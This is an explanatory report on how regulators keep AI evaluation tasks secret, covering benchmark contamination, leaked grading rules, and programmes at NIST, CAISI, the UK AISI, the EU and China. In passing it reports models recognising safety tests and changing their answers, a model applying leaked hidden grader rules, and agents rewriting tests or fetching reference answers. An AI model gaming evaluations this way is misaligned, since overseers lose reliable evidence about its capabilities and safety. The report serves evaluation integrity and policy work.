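# Secret government tests of AI models: who holds them, how they leak, and how they are replaced and contested

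## Why would a regulator keep an AI safety test secret?

A regulator-held test set is a collection of tasks for testing AI models that a public body, such as a ministry, standards agency or government research institute, controls and keeps secret from the models' developers. The regulator uses it to investigate questions in which the developer has a stake, such as whether a model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus, or whether it refuses when somebody asks for that help. A developer that has the test questions beforehand can prepare for them, deliberately or accidentally, and the regulator then learns little from the results. School examiners face the same problem and lock up the paper until the morning of the exam, but an AI test is much harder to keep secret.

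### How a test works, and how it goes wrong

Developers build a large language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, or tuning, the developer turns the base model into a product that follows instructions. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or another model grades the attempt, and the developer's software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

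A test works much like training, except that the model isn't adjusted afterward. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* (2025), a guide from the US standards agency, explains that an evaluation combines tasks that resemble real problems with automatic grading. Each task consists of a prompt or assignment, any files it needs, and a grading rule. For a multiple-choice question, the rule is the letter of the correct answer. For an agent, a model that can run programs and take many steps on its own, the rule is usually a script that inspects what the agent produced and records a score. The evaluator runs a few hundred tasks and reports the percentage solved. Because training tasks and test tasks have the same form, a developer can swap one for the other with little work.

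A model's test score is useful only as an estimate of how it would do on tasks the evaluator did not set. Researchers therefore use a held-out set, a group of tasks kept out of training and development. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) argues for a stricter standard for today's models, under which a test task should not even closely resemble anything the model has encountered. The paper describes contamination, the presence of test tasks or close copies in the training data, as one of the most important problems in the field.

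Safety tests have the same problem. If a developer learns which forty questions about nerve agents a regulator will ask, it can train the model to refuse those forty. The model could then get a perfect score and still give a helpful answer to a nerve agent question that wasn't on the test.

Keeping the tasks secret does not stop a model from recognising that it is being tested, because even a new task can look like a test. Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, put models into fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026), the model Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its responses in 60% of cases.

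### What known tasks do to a score

Outsiders rarely see training data, so researchers have had to infer contamination from indirect signs, such as a model that can finish a test question from its first half. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, by Pengfei Liu and colleagues (November 2026), reported much more direct evidence. The paper uses "benchleaking" to mean that a test's own tasks enter the training data, and "benchmaxxing" to mean training towards a test without having it, for example on look-alike tasks.

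Liu and colleagues tested four public base models on 20 well-known public benchmarks, or standard test sets. An evaluator normally shows a base model a few solved questions and then an unsolved one, and stops the model after it answers. Liu and colleagues let the models keep going. Because a base model continues text, it will then make up more questions and answers in the same style. But some models produced the next items in the real test set, in order, even though those items were not in the input. The researchers counted a task as leaked only if the output reproduced the complete question, any answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer word for word.

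HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of them along with the reference programs, in one case including the original author's misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, from another Chinese company, reproduced 9%. To measure the effect of the leaks, the researchers recomputed each model's average over the 20 benchmarks with every leaked task marked wrong. DeepSeek's average fell by 1.5 points, while Baidu's fell by 16.6, from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models.

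The 16.6-point loss doesn't measure how much weaker the model is, because the adjustment gives no credit for memorised problems, some of which the model might well have solved anyway. But the adjustment also removes credit only when the model reproduces both the question and the matching program. HumanEval+ reuses the HumanEval problems, but its reference programs can differ. Baidu's model reproduced 99% of the HumanEval+ questions but only 6% with the matching program, so it keeps most of its score on that test. If reproducing the question were enough to lose credit, the loss would be 24 points instead of 16.6.

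A test can remain valid after it is published. None of the four models reproduced a complete task from MATH-500, a public set of competition problems, although this does not prove that the problems were absent from their training data. But a regulator has to act on the score, and the score alone does not show whether publication has compromised the test.

Benchmaxxing, or over-preparing a model for a particular test, is harder to detect. Liu and colleagues also ran two finished models on 89 coding tasks and then on versions with changed requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. Over-preparation for the original tasks could explain these drops, but the altered tasks may also have been harder, which could explain them at least in part.

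### The hidden rules that anyone could download

The Chinese start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the main difference is that the new model had substantially more reinforcement learning in post-training. This makes the two models useful to compare.

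The test was Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work through a computer's command line. The agent sees the instructions for each task but not the test script that grades its work. In early November, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research reported that K3.1 Pro, in 23% of its attempts, cited rules from the test scripts as if they were part of its instructions. The model kept applying an old rule after they edited the task to contradict it.

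Liu and colleagues repeated the search for hidden rules. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and specifies no vocal ranges. When prompted to list its instructions, K3.1 Pro gave all four ranges that the test script checks. In attempts without that prompt, it stated at least one apparent hidden rule on 9 of 63 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on 1 of 63. An automatic judge counted these cases, and some of the nine may be good guesses, since harmony textbooks also give vocal ranges. Still, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in fifty, and guessing does not easily explain why a model would stick to a rule that its task file contradicts.

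Getting the hidden grading rules probably didn't require a break-in, because they were on the open internet. The release notes for Terminal-Bench 4.0, the version in this experiment, include a one-line command that downloads the tasks from a site called Harbor Hub. The documentation for Harbor, the software behind that site, defines a task as a directory that holds an instruction, an environment and a test script, so the grading rules come with the download. Public benchmarks of this type must also include a reference solution, according to Quesma's *The Anatomy of a Harbor Task*. The rules are hidden only from the agent and only during an attempt, because Terminal-Bench runs the test script in a separate software container.

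Earlier editions were just as open. Epoch AI, a research group, noted that anyone could view the tasks in a 2025 version, along with their solutions and tests, on the project's website and in its code repository. The files carried a canary string, a distinctive marker that helps people check whether a document has ended up in training data.

The most likely route is therefore that the files, or material derived from them, got into K3.1 Pro's post-training. Nobody has shown that Moonshot put them there deliberately, or that there was a leak through an API, the interface through which outsiders send prompts to a model that runs on its developer's or a cloud company's computers. The case does establish that a grading rule can leak just as a question can.

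### Two reasons to hide a task

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give two reasons an evaluator might keep its tasks from a developer. One is to keep the tasks out of training data so that scores stay meaningful. The other is that tasks in fields such as cybersecurity may contain sensitive and harmful information. Both reasons often apply to the same file and are easy to confuse, but they call for different precautions.

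To keep a test's scores reliable, a regulator has to hide the tasks from people who train models. It has to hide them from everyone else only because what those people post online may end up in training data. Once the regulator stops using a task, it can publish it, and outsiders can then check whether the task was a good test.

A task that asks how to make a nerve agent more stable, with the correct answer attached, is dangerous no matter who holds it, even after the regulator has stopped using it. The developer may not be the main worry, since its own safety staff may well hold similar material.

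A test of whether a model treats job applicants fairly needs to be secret only to keep it out of training data. NIST relies on that reason alone for a programme it launched in July 2026, which covers quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the agency withholds the data to reduce contamination. A biological-weapons task that every developer has seen is no longer useful as a test, but it must still be kept secret because its contents are dangerous.

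### What else could be secret

An official with a good reason to keep the test tasks secret may be tempted to use the same reason to withhold the grading rules, pass criteria and results. A fair check for each is whether disclosing it would let a developer raise its score without improving the model, as disclosing the tasks plainly would.

Whether grading rules need to be secret depends on how specific they are. The answer key or test script for a single task reveals nearly as much as the task itself, but a general rule, such as giving half a point for a partial answer, does not. CAISI, the centre at NIST that tests AI models, advises in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) that task prompts should state all the rules the evaluators mean to enforce, and only those, because otherwise the score partly measures how a model interprets ambiguous wording. The guide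 also suggests extra checks that the agent does not know about, such as running its program on values it has not seen. Evaluators can follow both recommendations by disclosing the standard and keeping the particular checks secret.

Pass criteria are more contentious. Truong, Wang and colleagues argue in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that evaluators should publish what a test measures and the evidence that it measures it, as the College Board does for the SAT, the American college admission test. But they would hide the scoring thresholds along with the questions and answers. Bucknall and colleagues also see reasons to withhold methods and metrics from the developer.

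The best support for this is a 2018 economic model by Ederer and colleagues, which Truong and colleagues cite. In the model, an employer is vague about how it will weigh several measures of performance, and workers respond by spreading their effort over all of them. The result holds when workers dislike risk and know more than the employer about their own strengths. It may carry over to a regulator that merges many scores into one.

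Secrecy is a poor fit for a simple pass mark. A developer that knows a model must refuse 95 of every 100 dangerous requests still does not know what the requests are. Disclosing the mark may lead the developer to stop working once the model is safely over it, which is a real drawback. But a company that could lose permission to sell a product has to know what standard the product must meet, and hiding the tasks already prevents memorisation.

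Results are the easiest of the four to publish, because a success rate over a few hundred tasks doesn't reveal what any of the tasks are. CAISI has published success rates for Kimi K3, with margins of error, on a mix of public and private benchmarks. But a test becomes less informative over time if a developer receives scores for successive versions of a model and uses them to guide its changes.

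### The life of a task

Custody means control over who can read, copy, run and grade the tasks, and it has to last from a task's first draft until after the task is retired. An exposure occurs whenever a task, its answer or a score derived from it reaches someone who could use it to prepare a model. In one invented task, an agent receives a copy of the software that runs a small waterworks and has to find a flaw that would let a stranger open the valves.

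A security expert writes the waterworks task, and colleagues must check that it is solvable and that the script grades it fairly. Terminal-Bench puts each new task through human reviewers, an AI judge and trial runs by several agents. That is good practice for an open benchmark, but if a secret test is checked by a judge or agent that runs on a developer's computers, the developer receives the task before testing begins. The writers can also reveal the task in their other work. Sculley and colleagues recall an earthquake prediction contest in which a research paper had described the test data, with a graph, and a few teams found the paper and used it.

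The finished folder, which holds the instruction, software, test script and worked solution, then sits in storage, and copies accumulate in backups and on laptops. Sculley and colleagues have seen private test data leak because somebody failed to keep old versions private. In August 2026, Chivers, of the news site Semafor, reported that the answers to a cybersecurity test set for Kimi K3 were freely available online.

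To run a task, the regulator has to send it to the machine that runs the model. If it goes through the developer's API, Sculley and colleagues would treat the task as leaked from that moment. Truong and colleagues point out that an API receives the full text every time, whereas people who sit a school exam take away only what they remember. Internet access adds to the risk, because an agent may type phrases from the task into a search engine. It may also find the answers there. NIST cites an experiment in which Scale AI blocked its agents from Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, and their performance fell by about 15%. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline.

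Grading a test can expose its answer key. If no script can judge the result and the regulator uses another AI model instead, whoever operates that model receives the key. The agent being tested is also a risk. According to NIST, researchers at the evaluation group METR have seen models rewrite the tests or obtain the reference answer.

When the regulator reports its results, including the waterworks task as a worked example would make the report far more convincing, but the regulator could no longer use it as a secret test. Transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, also reveal the task. CAISI suggests releasing data on a representative subset and holding back the rest.

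The regulator eventually retires the task because it is too easy or too many people have seen it. It can then publish the task, unless the flaw in the waterworks software is real and still unfixed. It should first check for nearly identical tasks still in use, since publishing one could give away the others. The benchmark WinoGrande, for example, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word. Liu and colleagues discounted their matches on it because a model that has one sentence of a pair can write the other without having seen it.

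Exposures add up quickly. Suppose a regulator has 400 tasks, and five developers each release four models a year. If it gives every task once to every model, it carries out 20 tests and 8,000 task runs a year. After the first round, all five developers' systems have received all 400 tasks. By the end of the year, each developer's systems have received every task four times, and the tasks were new only the first time. If all the models run on their developers' own computers, that makes 8,000 exposures a year, not counting accidental leaks such as a lost laptop.

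## Which public bodies already hold secret tests of AI?

Government bodies in the United States, Britain and China already test AI systems on material that the developers have not seen. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also had the power to make developers open their models for testing. Participation in most of these programmes is voluntary. China is the main exception, since a public chatbot there generally has to pass testing before it can launch. The programmes also differ in where the model runs, which determines whether the developer receives the test tasks.

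### NIST's tests on other people's data

The newest programme is NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which NIST (2026) announced on 27 July. Data providers supply a dataset that nobody else can access and a meaningful task to go with it, and model providers submit models to be tested. For example, a hospital with unpublished scans could find out how well the leading models read them without releasing the scans or running the evaluation itself. NIST gets specialist material that it could not easily produce alone, but at least two organisations then hold each test.

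NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the first three tests. One has 641 images of measurements on quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons), and the model estimates the probability that each image shows no dot, one dot or two. Another has 10,000 images of short stretches of the human genome, each with a list of variants (places where the DNA differs from a reference), and the model decides whether the whole list is correct. The third has 3,000 sets of three video frames, and the model decides whether each set shows a public-safety event.

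The scores are public. In August 2026 NIST's *AITE Test Results* had a single entry, "Example Model 1", an open-source model from autumn 2025. It did worse than guessing on two of the three tests. Its error on the quantum dots was 0.27, while a model that answered "one third each" to every image would have an error of at most 0.22 by the formula in NIST (2026). Its average error rate on the genome images was 56%, against 50% for a coin toss. It did much better on the video frames, scoring 0.07 on a scale where a system that never reported an event would get 1 (NIST, 2026).

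In *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a question-and-answer page, NIST promises to treat submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government label for unclassified material that agencies must still protect. But in its road map, NIST (2026) lists security good enough for such data among its intentions for the finished programme, so it is unclear how much of that protection was in place at launch.

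NIST's published plans also don't specify where a closed model, one whose developer does not release its weights (the numbers that training produces), would run. NIST refers to a "sequestered environment" and asks developers to submit their models, which suggests that the software goes to NIST. But it also accepts "any model that can adhere to the API", and it has used "API" in two ways. In its face recognition tests, the API is a specification that submitted software has to follow, and the software runs on NIST's computers. In ARIA, a pilot programme for generative AI, NIST (2025) instead received API access to the applications it tested.

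The specifications for the three AITE tests don't specify whether NIST runs the models itself or calls them over an API. They only require the evaluator to give the model an image and a prompt and score the output, which can be done either way. The only model on the leaderboard was open source, so NIST could have run it itself. If NIST calls closed models over an API, their developers will receive the test images.

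NIST plans to expand AITE in four phases. In the first, it will accept very few outside tests and models while it works out how to collaborate. It will accept a small number in the second phase and a large number in the third, with continuous growth in the fourth. It eventually wants to have hundreds of tasks, datasets or domains and a fully automated process. Developers take part voluntarily, and the results have no legal force. NIST states that a published score is not an endorsement.

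### Face recognition tests that run inside NIST

NIST, a public body, tests private face recognition software without giving the developers the test data. Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) reports that NIST used to run these tests every two to four years. In 2017 it began accepting algorithms at any time, because the technology was improving quickly and companies wanted more frequent tests.

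Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), a company encrypts a compiled software library, which a computer can run but people cannot easily read, and sends it to NIST, where the test images are kept. The agency promises to protect the software as confidential business information and not to share it without permission. The company accepts that NIST will publish all its results under the company's name, and it waives any claim against the agency over the test. It can withdraw without a public record only before NIST receives the software.

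According to *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), NIST first checks on a separate set of images that the program gives the same outputs at NIST as it did at the company. These images are useless for training and may not resemble the test images. NIST then measures speed and runs the full test on its own computers. The program is not allowed to learn from the images or contact any server. If NIST catches it trying to connect to one, NIST stops all tests for that organisation, deletes the organisation's reports and may make the violation public.

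Developers still learn a good deal. They know beforehand which types of image to expect, such as visa photographs, police mugshots or pictures taken in uncontrolled conditions. Afterwards they see error rates for whole datasets, for particular groups of people and for particular types of image. Grother and colleagues explain that NIST accepts one submission every four months, both to save computing time and to limit how fast companies can use those figures to tune their software to the hidden images. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a page last updated in April 2025, still lists the four-month limit for the main tests, which allows a company about three attempts a year. The AITE road map includes no such limit, only a queue in which NIST tests models in the order they arrive.

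NIST uses the same approach for other kinds of data. In a fingerprint test, it bars participants from accessing the test images before, during and after the evaluation, and gives them similar public images to practise on. For a video test, NIST (2019) invited teams to submit software that it would run on its own hardware, using withheld footage. The face programme still attracts newcomers. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports first entries from Iris ID and the Vietnamese company FPT Telecom.

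The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a research project funded by the US National Institutes of Health, also keeps hidden test data. It releases most of the scans it collects and withholds roughly a fifth for independent tests of medical software. One purpose of these tests is to provide evidence for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before they go on sale. A good result can support a company's application, but the FDA still makes the decision.

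Large language models are harder to test in this way. A face recognition library can run on an ordinary cluster of Linux computers, but a leading language model needs many specialised chips. The model's weights are also among its developer's most valuable secrets, so a company willing to send NIST a face recognition library may refuse to send them.

### Confidential safety tests in the United States and Britain

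CAISI works on more dangerous subjects than AITE and publishes less about its methods. In May 2026 NIST announced that a task force called TRAINS would assess models before release for national-security risks, focusing on cybersecurity, biological security and chemical weapons. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that CAISI oversees the group, which draws on the defence, energy and homeland security departments and on the intelligence and health agencies. TRAINS has not disclosed which benchmarks it will use.

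In its published assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI used nine well-known public benchmarks and an internal one called PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a command-line tool in a different programming language. CAISI disclosed the test's name and general subject but kept its contents private, so readers cannot check whether the tasks are fair.

CAISI can test a model without using the developer's machines if the model has open weights, which anyone can download and run. In March 2026 it looked for companies to host such models for it (CDO Magazine, 2026). The contractors would have to make new models available quickly and avoid keeping data from CAISI's tests. MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* describes this as a notice to help the agency plan its purchases, so the notice is not evidence that CAISI had bought any hosting. Such a contract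 would keep the prompts away from the model's developer, but the hosting company would still process them.

CAISI depends on agreements with companies to test closed models. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to provide versions with few or no guardrails, the safety measures that make a model refuse dangerous requests. This lets testers find out what a model can do even when the public version would refuse. The government has not published the details of the agreements, including what a company learns about its results, or a federal testing framework from August 2026. In May 2026 participation was still voluntary, although the White House was considering an order that would require approval before release. CAISI also has an agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Singapore also keeps some test prompts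 private.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has given fuller reasons for its secrecy. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name in February 2025, explains that AISI holds two kinds of sensitive information. Companies give it confidential access to unreleased models, and its own work produces knowledge about how to misuse AI and remove safeguards. AISI also has to protect the integrity of its tests, so it wants companies to guarantee that they will not log its prompts, and it does not want to reveal its full testing method to them.

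AISI asks for a promise that its prompts won't be logged, which would be unnecessary if every model ran on AISI's own computers. It also asks for access to an API that lets it fine-tune models, which means training them further on chosen examples. Both requests suggest that at least some of its work takes place on developers' or cloud companies' computers. In that case, secrecy depends partly on the company that AISI is testing.

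AISI staff work in groups with named members and see only what their role requires. The institute gives a code name to each main AI company and to each round of pre-release testing. It designs, reviews and approves its tests before it receives a model, because the time before a release is short. The fastest automated tests take a few days, and the most thorough human work takes several weeks. Preparing early improves quality, but finished tasks then have to be stored secretly until the model arrives. AISI publishes Inspect, the software that runs many of its tests, so outsiders can examine the software without seeing the tasks.

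AISI does give companies some feedback, such as describing an attack that gets around a model's safeguards so that the company can fix the weakness. It was still working out how much to disclose when a finding might affect national security, and how much a company needs to know before it will trust a result. AISI also considered the science too immature for its tests to certify a model as safe. That is a good reason to be cautious about using the tests to approve a model for release, even if the tasks never leak.

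### Europe's power to demand access

The European Union has a stronger legal tool in Article 92 of its AI Act, which covers general-purpose AI models, those that can perform many different tasks. The Commission's AI Office may evaluate such a model to check whether a company is complying with the law, if the documents the office requested are insufficient. It may also evaluate one to investigate risks that could affect the whole Union, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work.

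The Commission can request access to a developer's model through an API or by other technical means, including access to source code. Its request must give the legal basis, purpose, reasons and a deadline, but the law does not require the Commission to hand over the test questions. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026.

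The AI Office has the power to test models but still needs tests to run, so it has been buying outside help. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance. The work covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation and wider social risks, as well as an interface for testing agents. Contractors may therefore write or handle much of the material behind a binding European decision. If the Commission tests a model through its developer's API, the tests could also leak because the developer receives the prompts.

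### China's chatbot exam

China has the clearest case of a binding official test, although it mainly tests what chatbots will say about politics and other restricted subjects. The country's interim rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires providers of public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities (解 and 赵, 2023, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*). The filing for a large language model goes through the provincial internet regulator to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to the Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. A service built on a model that has already completed this process goes through a separate registration.

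Many services go through the system. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) lists 48 services that completed filing in January and February 2026, and another 46 applications or functions that completed registration. Distributors can also help enforce the rules. Two weeks before the 2023 rules took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services, telling their developers that they lacked the licences required under related rules on synthetic media.

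The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, describes what a safe service should do. It requires that at least 90% of a model's sampled output be free of 31 listed types of risk. The model should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that try to draw out illegal content, and it should answer all others. Without the last requirement, a model could pass easily by refusing everything. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website, lists the standard as recommended rather than mandatory. But the standard supports filing and official testing, so a company that needs approval has a strong reason to follow it.

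The standard's 2,000 questions are better understood as the minimum size of a question bank that the company itself maintains. The standard defines the bank as questions that can cause the company's own model to produce risky output. Among the measures a company may adopt, it lists updating the bank continuously, using it to improve the model, and testing again after every improvement or upgrade. Press accounts have made the standard sound more like a secret exam. Telecom Live's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes a 2,000-question test and a requirement to refuse at least 95% of prompts designed to trigger sensitive content.

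This is the opposite of a held-out set. The advice makes sense as safety training, but the bank then works as a test only if the company tries new questions on the model before training on them. DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud also helped draft the standard, alongside universities and government bodies.

In practice, companies may have to prepare far more than 2,000 questions. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a Wall Street Journal report from July 2024 in which people familiar with the process put the number at 20,000 to 70,000. Companies also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that their model would decline to answer, roughly half of them about politics. Companies therefore give their questions to an official whose own questions they may know very little about.

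The regulator's own questions are the secret part of the exam. Euronews (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported in July that officials would question models from large companies and start-ups about political subjects and President Xi Jinping. One company's model failed the first round for reasons unclear to the company, and passed only after some guesswork and adjustment. Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* reports that officials also reviewed training data and safety procedures. An employee of a company in Hangzhou described a special team that came to the office and monitored meetings, and said that passing took several months.

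If these accounts are typical, the regulator protects its questions partly by withholding explanations. This makes it harder for companies to prepare for the next round, but also gives them little basis for fixing a real fault or challenging a mistaken result. The questions may not stay secret for long if officials type them into the company's own system.

Local authorities also use contractors. The Shanghai Cyberspace Administration's undated procurement notice *互联网新技术新应用安全评估专项* requires a supplier to provide at least 28 safety assessments of online services, a category that includes generative AI, and tools to test large models. The supplier must also help the regulator advise companies by telephone and guide them through their filing papers. This saves the regulator from hiring its own specialists, but it puts people who may know how the tests work in contact with the companies that have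 to pass them.

Telecom Live describes a "cottage industry" of agencies that work like test-preparation services and help companies train their chatbots to pass. These agencies don't need stolen questions, because the risk categories are public and consultants can learn from each client's experience. A regulator can't tell from a pass alone whether a model handles the whole subject as the government wants or has only learned to answer the kinds of question officials usually ask.

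Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) reports that the U.S. State and Commerce Departments tested Chinese models on similar subjects, using a standard set of questions in Chinese and English to measure how closely the answers followed Beijing's official positions. The departments had not announced the project, though a State Department official said they might publish the evaluations to draw attention to ideological bias.

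### The programmes compared

| Programme | Who writes the tasks | Where the model runs | What the developer learns | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AITE | Outside data providers, working with NIST | Unclear for closed models | Its scores and those of other models, all public | None; voluntary |
| NIST face recognition tests | NIST | On NIST's computers, with no outside connections | Image types beforehand; detailed error rates afterwards | None; voluntary |
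| MIDRC withheld scans | MIDRC, from scans that medical institutions contribute | Under MIDRC's control | Performance results, without the scans | None directly; can support an FDA application |
| CAISI safety tests | CAISI and other federal agencies; some tests are public benchmarks | Contractors sought for open-weight models; undisclosed for closed ones | Terms undisclosed | None as of May 2026; agreements are voluntary |
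| UK AISI | AISI, with outside experts | At least partly on company or cloud systems, judging by its access requests | Selected findings and advice on safeguards, without the full method | None; not a certificate of safety |
| European Commission, Article 92 | AI Office, appointed experts or contractors | Through an API or other access that the Commission demands | The legal basis, purpose and reasons for the request | Binding access, with fines; can lead to restrictions or withdrawal |
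| China's chatbot tests | Companies write their own banks; officials add unpublished questions | Undisclosed; officials have worked at company offices | Public standard; reportedly little explanation of a failure | Required before launch for public services that could influence opinion |

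## Who should write the tasks, and who should hold them?

For a secret test, somebody has to write the tasks, hold them until they are needed, run them on the model, grade the results and pay for it all. A regulator can do all five jobs or leave some to others. NIST, for instance, does almost everything itself in its face recognition tests but relies on outside data providers for the tasks in AITE.

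A 2026 pilot split the jobs further. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the research institute AVERI tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased prompts from MLCommons, a non-profit that develops industry benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested the same model on its own prompts. As *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains, these prompts were meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore, which a foreign supplier might not have known how to do.

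Each time the work is split between organisations, more people could leak a task, and some of them may later work for a developer. But if one body does every job, it can make mistakes or favour a company without anyone else noticing. Good planning can limit how many people see the tasks even when several organisations take part. MLCommons runs AILuminate, a safety benchmark that sends a chatbot 12,000 secret prompts and counts the harmful responses. A group of AI models grades the responses, and MLCommons needed people to label sample responses to train some of these models. The samples came from a separate practice set, according to *AILuminate* (2025), so the two labelling companies could label them without seeing the secret prompts.

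### The maths test that OpenAI owned

FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. The public learned only that day that OpenAI had supported the test, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

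Epoch AI later disclosed the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and solutions for all but a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. OpenAI would own those too, but would receive only the problems. Withholding the solutions protects the set only partly, because a developer can learn a lot from a question without its answer.

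Epoch AI could test any company's models on the FrontierMath problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. A regulator that wanted a copy would therefore have needed the consent of a company it might want to test.

Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's role. It asked before the November announcement and received it in time for the o3 announcement in December. Epoch AI then acknowledged OpenAI's support but did not yet explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could read them.

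Many of the mathematicians did not know that an AI company was sponsoring their work, although the agreement did allow Epoch AI to tell them. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use them, according to a forum post that The Decoder cites. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said there was a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the material.

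None of this shows that OpenAI trained on it. A jump from 2% to 25% could simply mean that o3 was much better at mathematics. Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied that the company had used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development, and Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But Glazer added that Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-back problems.

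Epoch AI stored the problems and tested models on them, but OpenAI could also read and run most of them, and it decided who else could have them. A regulator that pays an outsider to hold its tasks should settle in writing who owns them, who may read them and who may disclose the arrangement. The contract should also ban more than training on the tasks, because a developer that promises only not to train on them can still run them on several versions of a model and keep the version that scores best.

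The writers also deserve to know who will see their work. Epoch AI has promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly.

### Taking the money without sharing the tasks

The ARC Prize Foundation is a non-profit that runs ARC-AGI, a series of tests of how well AI systems learn and adapt to tasks they haven't seen. It accepts donations from AI companies and names all its donors. Under its *Official Testing Policy*, sponsors get no privileged access to unpublished tasks and no influence over methods or the timing of results. Staff and board members must disclose any shares, advisory roles, or past or pending jobs at a company whose models they test, and they take no part in decisions about that company. Three outside academics review the policy, but not every result.

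This doesn't keep the tasks away from sponsors completely. When the foundation tests a sponsor's model through an API, the tasks go to the sponsor's computers, as they would to any other developer's, and the foundation relies on a promise not to store them. But the sponsor cannot study the tasks beforehand or run them whenever it likes, as OpenAI could with most of FrontierMath.

MLCommons also takes money from AI developers. Google, Intel, Meta, NVIDIA and Qualcomm funded the early work of the group behind AILuminate, according to MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability*. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the many organisations that have contributed to the group. But MLCommons hired outside firms to write the prompts and kept ownership of them. It invited six of more than 25 candidates to submit full proposals. Six MLCommons members scored the proposals, and a seventh managed the process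 without scoring. Three firms won, and each wrote about a third of the prompts.

MLCommons defends its independence in *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* on the grounds that its directors have a legal duty to the organisation, several outside firms write the prompts, and it sees "little to no long-term incentive" to cheat. The argument about incentives is weak, because a company about to launch a product has an obvious short-term reason to want a good grade. Using several outside writers is a better safeguard, since it doesn't depend on anyone's good intentions.

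MLCommons (2026) is changing who writes the prompts. It plans to accept work from its own staff, volunteers from member organisations, hired specialists and members of the public whose identity it has confirmed. It argues that relying on a few suppliers limits how varied the prompts are and how quickly they can be produced. Every prompt will have a record of its author, date, method and reason for inclusion.

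A wider range of writers should produce a better test. But if a developer's employees can volunteer, some of them will know secret prompts that MLCommons may use on their employer's models, and the published plan does not rule this out. When MLCommons grades a developer's model, it could use the authorship records to leave out every prompt that the developer's employees wrote.

### When the same firms write tests and training data

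Large tests need more writers than most regulators could employ. In 2024 MLCommons invited bids to write about 50,000 prompts in each of four languages, with the finished work due on 1 October, less than eleven weeks after applications closed. Data companies, which hire large numbers of people to write and label examples for AI, are among the few organisations that can work at that scale. Developers buy training data from the same industry.

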